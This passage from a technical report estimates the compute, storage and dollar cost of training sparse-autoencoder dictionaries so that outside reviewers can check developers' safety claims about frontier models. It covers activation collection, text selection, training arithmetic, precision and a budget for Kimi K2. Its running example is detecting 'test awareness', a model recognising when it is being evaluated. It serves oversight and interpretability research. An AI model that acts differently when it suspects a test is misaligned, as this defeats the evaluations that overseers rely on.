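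Developers sometimes use far more tokens than these rules give. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, trained on 136 billion tokens, each used once. That is about 13 times as many tokens as the GPT-4 trend would give for a dictionary of this width. At Goodfire's speed, collecting that many activations would take 21,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,650 for a reviewer who follows the trend.

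### Storing activations or training on them as they arrive

The reviewer can save the activations to disk and train the dictionary later, or train it while the model is still producing them (streaming).

Google's interpretability team stored activations rather than recomputing them for its first large release of dictionaries, which covered the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 110 TB at 4 bytes per number. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. The advantage is probably greater for a frontier model, because storage per token grows only with d, while the arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters in use.

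Reviewers will also likely need the same activations several times, for pilot runs at different widths and sparsities and for training with at least two seeds to see how much the dictionary depends on its initialization. If they store the activations, they can do all of this without running the frontier model again.

Storage does need fast disks, because a dictionary is such a shallow network that training can use activations faster than a disk supplies them. Training a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second, and at that speed one pass through the 110 TB takes 28 hours. Lieberum and colleagues therefore built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data after one read from disk. Some jobs ran faster than others, and different dictionaries did not always see the same data or see it in the same order. They found the gain in speed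 well worth this inconsistency. But a reviewer who wants to measure the effect of the seed alone would need to keep the data and its order fixed, because otherwise differences between dictionaries could also come from the data.

Streaming makes sense when disk space is short, the disks are slow, or the reviewer already knows which settings to use. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained this way on three open models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran text through the model to fill a buffer with activations, trained the dictionary on samples from the buffer, and then refilled it with new text. The drawback is that the model and the dictionary have to run at the same time, so the slower one holds up the other. A second dictionary needs another pass through the model unless it trains alongside the first.

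Both methods need shuffling, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and have related activations. The Gemma 2 dictionaries were trained on batches of 4,096 activations from passages of 1,024 tokens, so without shuffling each batch would have covered only about four passages. Anthropic found that cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that jointly imitate the computation of many layers, did significantly worse when trained without shuffling. But fully shuffling billions of activations is probably unnecessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million and speculated that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though they didn't test this. With d = 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, a million activations occupy 16 GB, which fits in one machine's main memory, so streaming can include reasonable shuffling without much extra hardware.

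Some reviewers will also consider keeping only a sample of the activations. This reduces storage, but the model still has to process all the text, and the replication may be weaker. Ghosh and colleagues kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of each refill, which gave training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations. In one set of dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, reconstruction at the smaller sizes was already close to the full-data result. But only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched features in the dictionary trained on all 500 million. A reviewer testing a claim about a particular feature would therefore stop collecting too soon if they tracked only reconstruction error.

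Random sampling gave better reconstruction than picking activations that lay far apart from each other, and it did better on most tests that intervene on features. It is therefore the safer choice for claims about what effects features have. Picking activations that lay far apart gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but it also favoured unusually large activations.

### Collecting every layer

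A reviewer may not know which layer to examine, or may suspect that the concept appears at a layer the developer didn't study. Collecting activations from every layer takes no more arithmetic than collecting them from the last one, because the model computes all the layers in order anyway. The server only has to copy more of the results. If the reviewer wants just a middle layer, the server could in principle stop there and skip about half the arithmetic, though Goodfire doesn't mention doing this.

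The amount of data, however, grows in proportion to the number of layers. Take a model with 80 layers and d = 8,192, running at Goodfire's speed with 2 bytes per number:

| | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Data per node | 0.23 GB per second | 18 GB per second |
| Data from ten nodes | 2.3 GB per second | 183 GB per second |
| Storage for 3 billion tokens | 49 TB | 3.9 PB |

If the storage system could accept only 20 GB per second, the six-hour run would take about 55 hours, with the GPUs idle most of the time. The reviewer would pay for about 4,400 GPU-hours instead of 480.

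Storing activations takes petabytes even for small models, as Google's releases show. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 19 PB for three places in every layer of two models, the larger with 9 billion parameters. For the later Gemma 3 release, with models of up to 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB.

To check a single safety claim, it's better to find the right layer first. Storing activations for a random 5% of tokens at all 80 layers takes as much space as storing them for every token at four layers, about 200 TB for a 3-billion-token run. The 5% sample provides 150 million activations per layer, enough to train small pilot dictionaries. The reviewer can then collect the full set at the one or two layers where the concept in the claim shows up most clearly.

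### Choosing the text

The text costs little compared with the computing, but choosing the wrong text can make the run useless. By Anthropic's frequency rule, a dictionary with 1 million live features has about a 50% chance of including a concept that appears 3,000 times in a run of 3 billion tokens. The next table shows how many examples of test awareness different texts might contain. The frequencies are assumptions chosen to show how widely the results can vary.

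| Text | Frequency of the concept | Examples in 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 1 in 1 billion | 3 |
| Conversations with users | 1 in 10 million | 300 |
| Web text with 1% test transcripts | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

On these assumptions, a reviewer who ran the model only on web text would use 480 GPU-hours and almost certainly find no feature for test awareness. Running it on ordinary conversations would probably not reveal one either.

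Pretraining text, mostly web pages, books and code, is still the usual starting point. It covers a wide range of concepts, and features learned from it often work on other kinds of input. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features that responded to images even though the dictionary had been trained only on text. Some features responded to both abstract discussion and concrete instances of a concept, for example both discussion of security vulnerabilities and code containing them. The researchers regard these observations as very preliminary. If the pattern held for test awareness, articles about AI evaluations might be enough to produce a feature that becomes active when the model is being evaluated. The GPT-4o dictionary relied on similar transfer. Researchers trained it on pretraining text run through the base model, then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions.

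Transfer can fail for behaviour that models learn in post-training, and refusal is the best-studied example. Researchers can find a direction in a chat model's activations that is closely tied to its refusals. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, tested whether dictionaries for a small Qwen chat model could express this direction with a few understandable features. Dictionaries trained on web text could not. Their most relevant feature was too coarse, and steering with it worked less well than steering with the refusal direction. The report proposed training the dictionaries on conversations.

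In a Gemma model the failure was milder. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) further trained existing dictionaries on conversations. The original dictionaries rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 (1 is a perfect match), and the retrained ones reached 0.98, which reduced the angular error from about 31 degrees to 11. Yet the two sets had similar scores for preserving the model's predictions, so a reviewer can't rely on such general scores to detect that the training text was wrong for the claim.

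Anthropic's frequency data left open whether adding text about a concept when training the dictionary can make up for the concept's rarity in the model's own training. In both refusal studies, the model stayed the same and only the dictionary's training text changed, which was enough to change what the dictionary captured. A rare concept such as test awareness may not respond the same way, but these results make the approach more promising.

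*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) provides some evidence on how to find suitable text. It trained dictionaries for specialised subjects, starting from a small seed set, which for physics was about 9,200 tokens of papers. The most useful simple method was to search a large collection for passages similar in meaning to the seed. Training on the full collection of general web text gave the worst results. Training repeatedly on the seed set improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions, probably because the dictionary had learned the format of the papers along with the physics.

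The same thing could happen with prompts built around a safety claim. By the frequency rule, 300,000 tokens of test transcripts would be enough if the concept were present on one token in 100. But a few hundred transcripts from one test suite share wording, tools and layout, and a feature could easily track those instead of the concept. The reviewer should use transcripts from many tests and a similar number from genuine use in the same format. A feature that is active only on the tests is then more likely to be about testing. It would be sensible to hold some test suites out of training and check the feature on them afterwards.

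For claims about how a model behaves as an agent, the transcripts should include long tasks with tool calls, ideally written by the target model. McDougall and colleagues did something similar for conversations, taking users' prompts from two public collections and having the Gemma models write the replies. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained its cross-layer transcoders on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. Nobody seems to know the best proportions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) increased the share of conversations to match its safety tests on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and put every example in the model's chat format, but describes the best mix as unclear.

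To check a claim about test awareness, reviewers could reasonably use mostly pretraining text, a substantial share of ordinary conversations, and a few percent of agent transcripts, split between tests and real use. Generating new transcripts requires the slow decode phase. If decode ran at a tenth of the speed of prefill, generating 30 million tokens, or 1% of a 3-billion-token run, would take about 48 GPU-hours and add 10% to the GPU time for collection. Generating all 3 billion would take 4,800 GPU-hours. It is therefore worth asking the developer for existing transcripts first, especially the ones behind the disputed claim.

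## Training the dictionary: arithmetic, memory and hardware

The cost of training a dictionary with n features on T activations of length d comes from arithmetic and memory. The amount of arithmetic determines how long training takes, and the memory required determines how many GPUs the reviewer needs to start.

### The cost formula

A dictionary has about 2nd parameters, because the encoder and the decoder each have n × d weights. Training on one token takes six multiplications by a table of that size. Done in full, each takes about 2nd operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU code that skips the features that aren't active on a token, for five of the six:

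| Step | Dense operations per token | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder computes the scores | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder rebuilds the activation | 2nd | 2kd |
| Correction to the decoder weights | 2nd | 2kd |
| Correction to the feature values | 2nd | 2kd |
| Correction to the encoder weights | 2nd | 2kd |
| Correction to the input offset | 2nd | close to 0 |

The last row is there because many designs subtract a learned offset from the activation before encoding it. The code can add up that correction over a whole batch and multiply by the encoder weights once. The dense column adds up to 12nd per token, so the cost of the whole run is:

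operations = 12 × n × d × T

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) gets the same total from the rule of thumb that training a neural network takes six operations per parameter per token. For 1 million features, d = 8,192 and 6.6 billion tokens, the total is 6.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

The first step has to stay dense, because finding the k largest scores requires computing all n of them. The other five become tiny. With 1 million features and k = 128, the four steps that depend on k together add 0.05% to the arithmetic of the first. This leaves about 2 × n × d operations per token, a sixth of the dense total, which is why Gao and colleagues give sixfold as the theoretical limit. The time saving from this alone is probably less than sixfold, because the sparse steps fetch scattered weights from memory, which GPUs do less efficiently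 than large, regular multiplications.

Sparse kernels best suit designs that keep the k largest scores. The Gemma Scope dictionaries instead use JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Its usual training method also sends corrections through some inactive features. Anthropic's interpretability team thought skipping those corrections might do no harm, but had not tried it. McDougall and colleagues later used a variant of the kernels in a JumpReLU release, so the two can be combined.

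Running the frontier model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use. If P parameters are in use, the formula implies that dense training takes more arithmetic than running the model when n is above P/(6d). With ideal sparse kernels, that happens when n is above P/d. For a model with 100 billion parameters in use and d = 8,192, these thresholds are about 2 million and 12 million features.

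### Published estimates and measured runs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published cost estimates for training cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models, which provide a check on the formula. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. It therefore has one encoder vector and, on average, about L/2 decoder vectors, where L is the number of layers. An ordinary dictionary has one of each, so the formula becomes:

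operations = 6 × n × d × (1 + L/2) × T

Here n counts the features in all layers together.

| Model | L | d | Features | Tokens | Formula | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

The formula is within 3% of both estimates. If it omitted the extra decoders, the first result would be about one-seventh of Anthropic's estimate. The match makes sense because Anthropic had not implemented sparse kernels, so its estimates are for dense arithmetic.

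Ameisen and colleagues convert these totals into roughly 210 and 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, assuming the code reaches 50% of the chip's peak speed. Their numbers imply a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per H100-hour. The hours are estimates, not logs of actual runs, so the close match supports the operation count but doesn't show that 50% is realistic.

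Two measured runs suggest that 50% of peak is optimistic for a small team. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library, reports training a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and d = 2,048. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take 19 H100-hours at 50% of peak, so the run reached about 7% of peak. Cross-layer transcoders put a heavy load on the connections between GPUs, which may explain part of the gap.

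*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, August 2026) reports the other measurement, from a single-layer dictionary of 1,048,576 features that Goodfire trained on Gemma 2 2B with one H100. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.7831 seconds, so a billion tokens would take 53 hours. The formula gives 16 hours at 50% of peak speed, but the run reached only about 15%, partly because it deliberately repeated some arithmetic to save memory.

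The next table applies the formula to the token totals from the scaling trends, with d = 8,192. The last column assumes the full sixfold saving.

| Features | Operations | H100-hours, dense, 50% of peak | H100-hours, dense, 15% of peak | H100-hours, sparse kernels, 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 12 | 41 | 2 |
| 1 million | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 380 | 1,260 | 63 |
| 16 million | 6.6 × 10²² | 37,000 | 122,000 | 6,100 |

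A reviewer should start from the 15% column and revise it after timing a few hundred steps. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, even that pessimistic figure is much smaller than the 270 GPU-hours that collecting the activations would take at the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2. At 1 million features, training and collection cost about the same. At 16 million, dense training would cost far more than collection, so paying an engineer to get sparse kernels working would be worthwhile.

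### Memory

Training needs several numbers in memory for every weight. Besides the weight itself, there is its gradient, which is the direction and size of the correction that the current batch suggests. The usual optimiser, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At full precision each of these four numbers takes 4 bytes, so:

bytes = 16 × 2 × n × d

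At d = 8,192, a dictionary with 1 million features has 17 billion parameters and needs 275 GB of memory, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. A dictionary with 16 million features has 275 billion parameters, as many as a large language model, and needs 4.4 TB, which would completely fill 55 of these GPUs.

The scores also take up memory, because the encoder produces n of them for every token in the batch. Gao and colleagues found that the scores accounted for much of the memory in their runs. Most of their experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens. With 16 million features and 2 bytes per score, the scores for a batch that size take up another 4.4 TB. Gao and colleagues split the largest GPT-4 dictionary into 512 parts of 32,768 features each. GPT-4's d isn't public, but if it were 8,192, each part would need about 9 GB for its weights and optimiser and another 9 GB for its scores.

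Two of the most common ways to spread a large network over many GPUs rely on the network having many layers. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few layers and passes the data along. A sparse autoencoder has only an encoder and a decoder, so pipeline parallelism could use at most two GPUs. Fully sharded data parallelism stores a slice of every layer on every GPU and briefly assembles each layer in full when the computation reaches it. This works if each layer is a small part of the network, but the encoder and decoder each make up half of a sparse autoencoder. Gao and colleagues describe both methods as inapplicable. They also had few chances to overlap communication with computation, because there is rarely another layer to work on while data is in transit.

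The remaining option is to divide the dictionary by feature. Each GPU holds its own share of the features, computes their scores for every token, and produces a partial reconstruction. The GPUs then add their partial reconstructions over the network. With 131,072 tokens per step, d = 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, each GPU contributes 2.1 GB at each step. A design that keeps only the k largest scores needs another exchange before the reconstruction, because the largest scores on one GPU may not be among the largest overall.

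Large batches make this communication more efficient, which is why Gao and colleagues call them very important. Earlier projects used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, batch size made little difference to a dictionary's error at convergence but substantially affected the lowest error they could reach with a fixed amount of compute. A reviewer who uses a large batch and stops before convergence may therefore get a somewhat worse dictionary.

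Ameisen and colleagues suggest a way to cut this traffic, though they hadn't implemented it. Each GPU would hold the encoder weights for some of the features, and the decoder weights for all features but only some of the d output dimensions. The GPUs would then exchange only the active features. With k = 128, that is 128 values and 128 feature indices per token, instead of the 8,192 numbers exchanged by the usual method.

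Cross-layer transcoders make all of these problems worse. In Anthropic's setup, they multiply the network bandwidth needed per GPU by the number of layers in the model. McDougall and colleagues found that both parameters and dense arithmetic grow with the square of the number of layers. With sparse kernels, arithmetic grew roughly linearly, but the decoder weights still had to be spread over many devices. To shorten training, McDougall and colleagues also started their multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. A reviewer would need a strong reason to train a cross-layer transcoder, such as checking a claim about how a model computes something over several layers.

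Very wide dictionaries are also somewhat unstable to train. Gao and colleagues had to limit the size of gradients to stop GPT-4 runs from diverging at higher learning rates. At large scale, their additional loss for dead features occasionally returned an invalid number, which they replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing. A reviewer should save the dictionary often during training and budget for at least one failed run.

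### Training at lower precision

Storing numbers in fewer bytes saves memory, and chanind-goodfire tested how far precision can be reduced. The main experiment compared eleven training recipes that varied the precision of the weights, the multiplications and Adam's running averages. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B, over 500 million tokens.

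One test measured how well single features, or small groups of them, could predict the answers to 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Another measured reconstruction error on tokens at the start of a text, which were deliberately excluded from training. Activations on these tokens are unusually large, about 14 times the ordinary length in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. The table lists the Gemma errors alongside memory and speed for a dictionary of 1,048,576 features.

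| Recipe | Error on start tokens (full precision = 1) | Memory at 1,048,576 features | Seconds per 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1 | does not fit | – |
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit averages | 1.2 | 54 GiB | 0.80 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages | 23.5 | 46 GiB | 0.80 |
| The same with stochastic rounding | 2.1 | 46 GiB | 0.81 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit averages | 24.4 | 77 GiB | 0.99 |

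Lower precision in the weights and multiplications did almost no harm, but storing Adam's averages in 8 bits or fewer did. Ordinary rounding can erase a small update every time it occurs. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, favoring the closer value, so small updates survive on average. It removed most of the harm, used no extra memory and slowed each step by about 1.6%. The 4-bit recipe used more memory than the 8-bit one because the software library expanded all the compressed averages at once during each update.

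The 8-bit problem barely affected scores on the classification tasks. On Gemma, 8-bit averages lowered the score by 0.0027 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084. A reviewer who relied on a standard benchmark would have concluded that 8-bit training did no harm. How much the damage matters depends on the claim a reviewer is making. The damage appeared only on unusually large activations, and held-out tokens with small activations were unaffected, so a rare concept isn't automatically at risk. But some special tokens that come later in a text had the same problem, with 27 times the error. Chat and agent transcripts use special tokens to mark turns, so reviewers working with them should test those positions separately.

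The run with 1,048,576 features combined 8-bit averages with recomputation, in which the code processed feature scores in blocks of 65,536 and computed them again when needed instead of storing them all. At 524,288 features, recomputation cut memory by about half and made each step 39% slower. Each of the two techniques doubled the number of features that fit on the GPU. The run used 56.5 GiB with Gemma 2 2B loaded on the same H100, but it lasted only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens. It shows that a million features fit on the GPU and can be trained, but dictionary quality was measured only up to 524,288 features.

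It also applies to d = 2,304. At d = 8,192, assuming 16-bit gradients, the weights, gradients and averages would need about 103 GB with 8-bit averages and 137 GB with 16-bit ones. Either way, the reviewer needs at least two H100s, and training on a billion tokens would take around 190 H100-hours. Since 8-bit averages don't save a GPU here, it's probably better to use 16-bit averages and avoid the problem with 8-bit ones, although the evidence that 16-bit averages are safe comes from a single training run.

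Reviewers could easily run into two engineering problems from the study. At first, all eleven recipes ran out of memory at the same number of features, because a few small quantities kept at full precision forced the table of scores, the largest object in memory, to full precision too. Fixing this cut peak memory at the old limit from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB. The other problem affected dictionaries with a learned threshold for each feature. With the same settings and a target of 100 active features per token, full-precision training ended at 17 and 8-bit training at 70, and the difference did not show in the training loss. Keeping the thresholds' own averages at full precision appears to fix this, though only one short run supports it. A reviewer who wants to match the sparsity of a developer's dictionary should measure sparsity directly during training.

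### Designs that need less arithmetic

Sparse kernels leave most of the arithmetic in the encoder, so several newer designs try to shrink it. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts, and trained a small router to send each activation to one of them. This Switch SAE needs about 12ndT/N operations. On GPT-2 small, it often reached the same error as an ordinary dictionary while using about a tenth of the compute. This reduction should largely add to the one from sparse kernels, because each expert is an ordinary small dictionary whose encoder still accounts for most of the arithmetic.

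With the same number of features, Switch SAEs had higher error than ordinary dictionaries, partly because different experts learned the same features. Between 5% and 10% of their features had a near-copy, compared with almost none in ordinary dictionaries. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the design's limited gains to this lack of specialisation and proposes sending each activation to two or more experts, which loses some of the saving in computation.

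Duplicate features are a particular problem for checking safety claims. If four experts each have a feature for "this is a test", a reviewer who switches off only one will underestimate the effect. A reviewer who monitors only one will find it inactive whenever the router picks another expert, and could wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the concept. Mudide and colleagues didn't test steering, and acknowledge that duplication may complicate it.

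*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) introduces KronSAE, which builds each feature from a pair of simpler detectors. A feature is active only if both detectors are, and its value is the square root of the product of their values. Four detectors of one kind and four of another give 16 features, so the encoder computes 8 scores instead of 16. In the paper's tests, cutting the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% lowered explained variance by less than 1%. The features were also somewhat easier to interpret and showed less absorption.

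Those tests used at most 65,536 features, on models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer. The pairing rule also imposes a structure that the model's own concepts may not have. This hardly matters for a presence claim, but it gives the developer another reason to dismiss a negative result. The whole project, including preliminary research, used about 330 GPU-days on H100s, or 7,900 GPU-hours. That is many times the compute used for any single dictionary in it, which shows how much more compute it takes to develop a new method than to use one that already works.

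A different saving is available to reviewers who want to cover many layers. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, trained one dictionary for each group of neighbouring layers with similar activations. If collecting the activations costs A, training one dictionary costs C, and the model has L layers in G groups, then:

saving = 1 − (A + G × C) / (A + L × C)

Suppose a model's 80 layers are split into 40 groups, each sharing one dictionary. If collecting activations costs as much as training three dictionaries, grouping saves 48% of the total. If it costs as much as training 20, which is closer to the case for small dictionaries on a frontier model, grouping saves 40%. On three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, grouping cut training costs by up to half, with slightly worse reconstruction. It also did better than using the same compute to train a smaller dictionary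 for every layer. But each layer contributes only some of the training tokens, and a shared dictionary is less suited to a claim about one layer. Grouping therefore makes sense when a reviewer is searching for the right layer, but saves nothing once they have found it.

The ordinary design with sparse kernels seems the best choice for the main dictionary in a dispute. Its error and behaviour at large widths are better documented, and a developer would find it harder to blame the architecture for an unwelcome result.

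### Very large activations

The large activations at the start of a text can also spoil a dictionary trained at full precision. On certain tokens, usually the first, many language models produce huge values in a few entries of the activation vector. Researchers call these massive activations and connect them with attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations can make two common measures of a dictionary misleading.

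They trained small dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, generally with five seeds per model. In these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. A dictionary rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, which makes its overall error look tiny. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the error on everything else is approximately:

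error elsewhere = reported error / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is 0.97, so a reported error of 0.4% means an error of about 13% on the rest of the activation. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Information about a concept such as test awareness would probably be outside that direction.

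The other problem, which affects claims about what features do, is that the features that seem most important can be less reproducible than others. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model's predictions get when they switch each one off. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

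For example, suppose an activation has strength 10 along the dominant direction v, and w is a direction at right angles to it. One feature pointing along v with a value of 10 rebuilds the activation exactly. So do two features pointing along (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, each with a value of 7.07, because their w parts cancel. If training limits only the number of active features, it does little to favor either solution, and different seeds end up with different sets. Switching off one of the pair leaves 5v − 5w or 5v + 5w, which introduces a large error along w that the model never produced. The feature then looks very important, even though it represents nothing in particular. In four of the models, removing only the parts of such features that lie outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

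The older penalty on the size of the scores avoids this because it favors the single feature, which scores 10, over the pair, whose scores total 14.1. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another dictionary from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

The main fix is to remove the dominant direction before training. The reviewer estimates it from a sample of activations, subtracts each activation's component along it, trains the dictionary on the remainder, and adds the component back whenever the model needs the full activation. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations to find the direction, so the extra computation is negligible. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5%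 in the others. For a dictionary that has already been trained, excluding features that partly align with the dominant direction from the ranking made the top features about as reproducible.

Discarding the first token is common and sometimes sufficient. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) dropped these tokens when training transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B because they made training unstable. In that model, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so discarding the first token would have made almost no difference.

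Scaling every activation to the same length also helps. OpenAI did this for its GPT-2 dictionaries, and the error outside the dominant direction was only 3% higher than the reported error. OpenAI used the same scaling for GPT-4, so the published GPT-4 errors are probably not badly distorted. The two Gemma 2 models had the weakest dominant directions and didn't show the reproducibility problem, so training methods tested only on Gemma could still fail on another model.

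Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred in another seed. The study's dictionaries were also narrow, with four times as many features as the activation has numbers, and were trained on only 5 million activations. Even so, a reviewer should measure w on the pilot data before the main run, remove the dominant direction if it holds most of the variance, and report the error outside that direction in either case.

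## A worked budget from one layer to the whole model

Moonshot has published the dimensions of its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, and Goodfire has measured how fast a version of it runs while saving activations. Together these are enough to work out a budget in GPU-hours and dollars for a model of that size. The budget covers three cases:

- **Case A:** one layer, 1 million features and 3 billion tokens, which is about the right size for most presence and effect claims.
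- **Case B:** one layer, 16 million features and 40 billion tokens, the same as OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4.
- **Case C:** case B repeated at every layer of the model.

### The model and the price of a GPU-hour

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 61 layers and d = 7,168, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion of them on any one token, because nearly every layer sends the token to 8 of its 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Goodfire worked with a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, and the calculations below assume it has the same shape. If so, an activation takes 14,336 bytes at 2 bytes per number. Goodfire stored about 11,000 bytes per token, so its compression saved roughly 23%.

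An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. The completed-rental index gives more weight to large customers, so a small reviewer will probably pay closer to the advertised price. Prices also move quickly. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that one trading platform's H100 price had risen 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28.

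The budget uses a price of $2.95 per H100-hour throughout. Newer chips are faster but not obviously cheaper for this work. A B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would have to do the job 3.2 times as fast as an H100 to break even.

### Cases A, B and C step by step

The collection estimate uses Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. The training estimate uses the dense total of 12 × n × d × T operations and assumes the code runs at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, which is 50% of an H100's peak speed. "1 million" features means 1,048,576, and "16 million" means 16,777,216.

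For case A:

- Collection: 3 billion × 8 / (3,600 × 14,000) ≈ 480 GPU-hours
- Training: 12 × 1,048,576 × 7,168 × 3 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 150 GPU-hours

For case B:

- Collection: 40 billion × 8 / (3,600 × 14,000) ≈ 6,350 GPU-hours
- Training: 12 × 16,777,216 × 7,168 × 40 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10²² operations, or 32,000 GPU-hours
- Training with the full sixfold saving from sparse kernels: about 5,300 GPU-hours

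Case C requires 61 times as much training as case B. Collection stays at 6,350 GPU-hours if the reviewer saves every layer's activations in one pass, since the model computes them all anyway.

| Case | Collection, GPU-hours | Dense training, GPU-hours | Training with sparse kernels, GPU-hours | Cost, dense | Cost, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 150 | 25 | $1,900 | $1,500 |
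| B | 6,350 | 32,000 | 5,300 | $113,000 | $34,000 |
| C | 6,350 | 1.96 million | 326,000 | $5.8 million | $980,000 |

On 64 H100s, training in case B would take three weeks with dense code or three and a half days with ideal sparse kernels.

Case A trains on fewer than the 6.6 billion tokens needed for convergence according to the GPT-4 trend. Going through the stored activations a little more than twice would reach that total. This would add 180 GPU-hours of training, or about $530, without collecting more activations.

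Training the smaller dictionary (case A) on all 61 layers would take about 9,650 GPU-hours and cost $28,000, a quarter of the dense cost of case B at a single layer. Extra width costs more than extra layers here because a wider dictionary also needs more tokens.

### How far to trust the hours

The collection hours come from a real run, but pricing them at the H100 rate is a guess. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 would take up 1,040 GB. Eight H100s have only 640 GB in total, so Goodfire must have either stored the parameters at closer to half a byte each or used GPUs with more memory, such as H200s. An H200 cost $6.88 an hour in late November. At that price, collection would cost $3,300 in case A and $44,000 in case B.

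A team could also make collection cheaper. Running the model takes about 2 × 32.6 billion operations per token, so a node processing 14,000 tokens per second does 9.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If the GPUs were H100s, that is only 11% of their peak. This is why collection in case A takes three times as many GPU-hours as training, although it involves less arithmetic. Doubling the speed of collection would save about $700 in case A, which is less than the cost of a day of an engineer's time, and about $9,000 in case B.

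The 50% assumed for training is achievable, but probably not on a first attempt. Lieberum and colleagues measured 50.8% for a dictionary with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips, after working to optimise each step. The Goodfire run with a million features on one H100 reached about 15%. At 15%, dense training would take 500 GPU-hours in case A and 107,000 in case B.

Training time can differ widely between similar runs, even within the same team. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports training one dictionary on each of two small Qwen models, with the same text and the same ratio of features to d. One took 116 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the other took 352, although its model was slightly smaller. A reviewer who budgets exactly the amount given in one paper could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

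### Comparison with training the model itself

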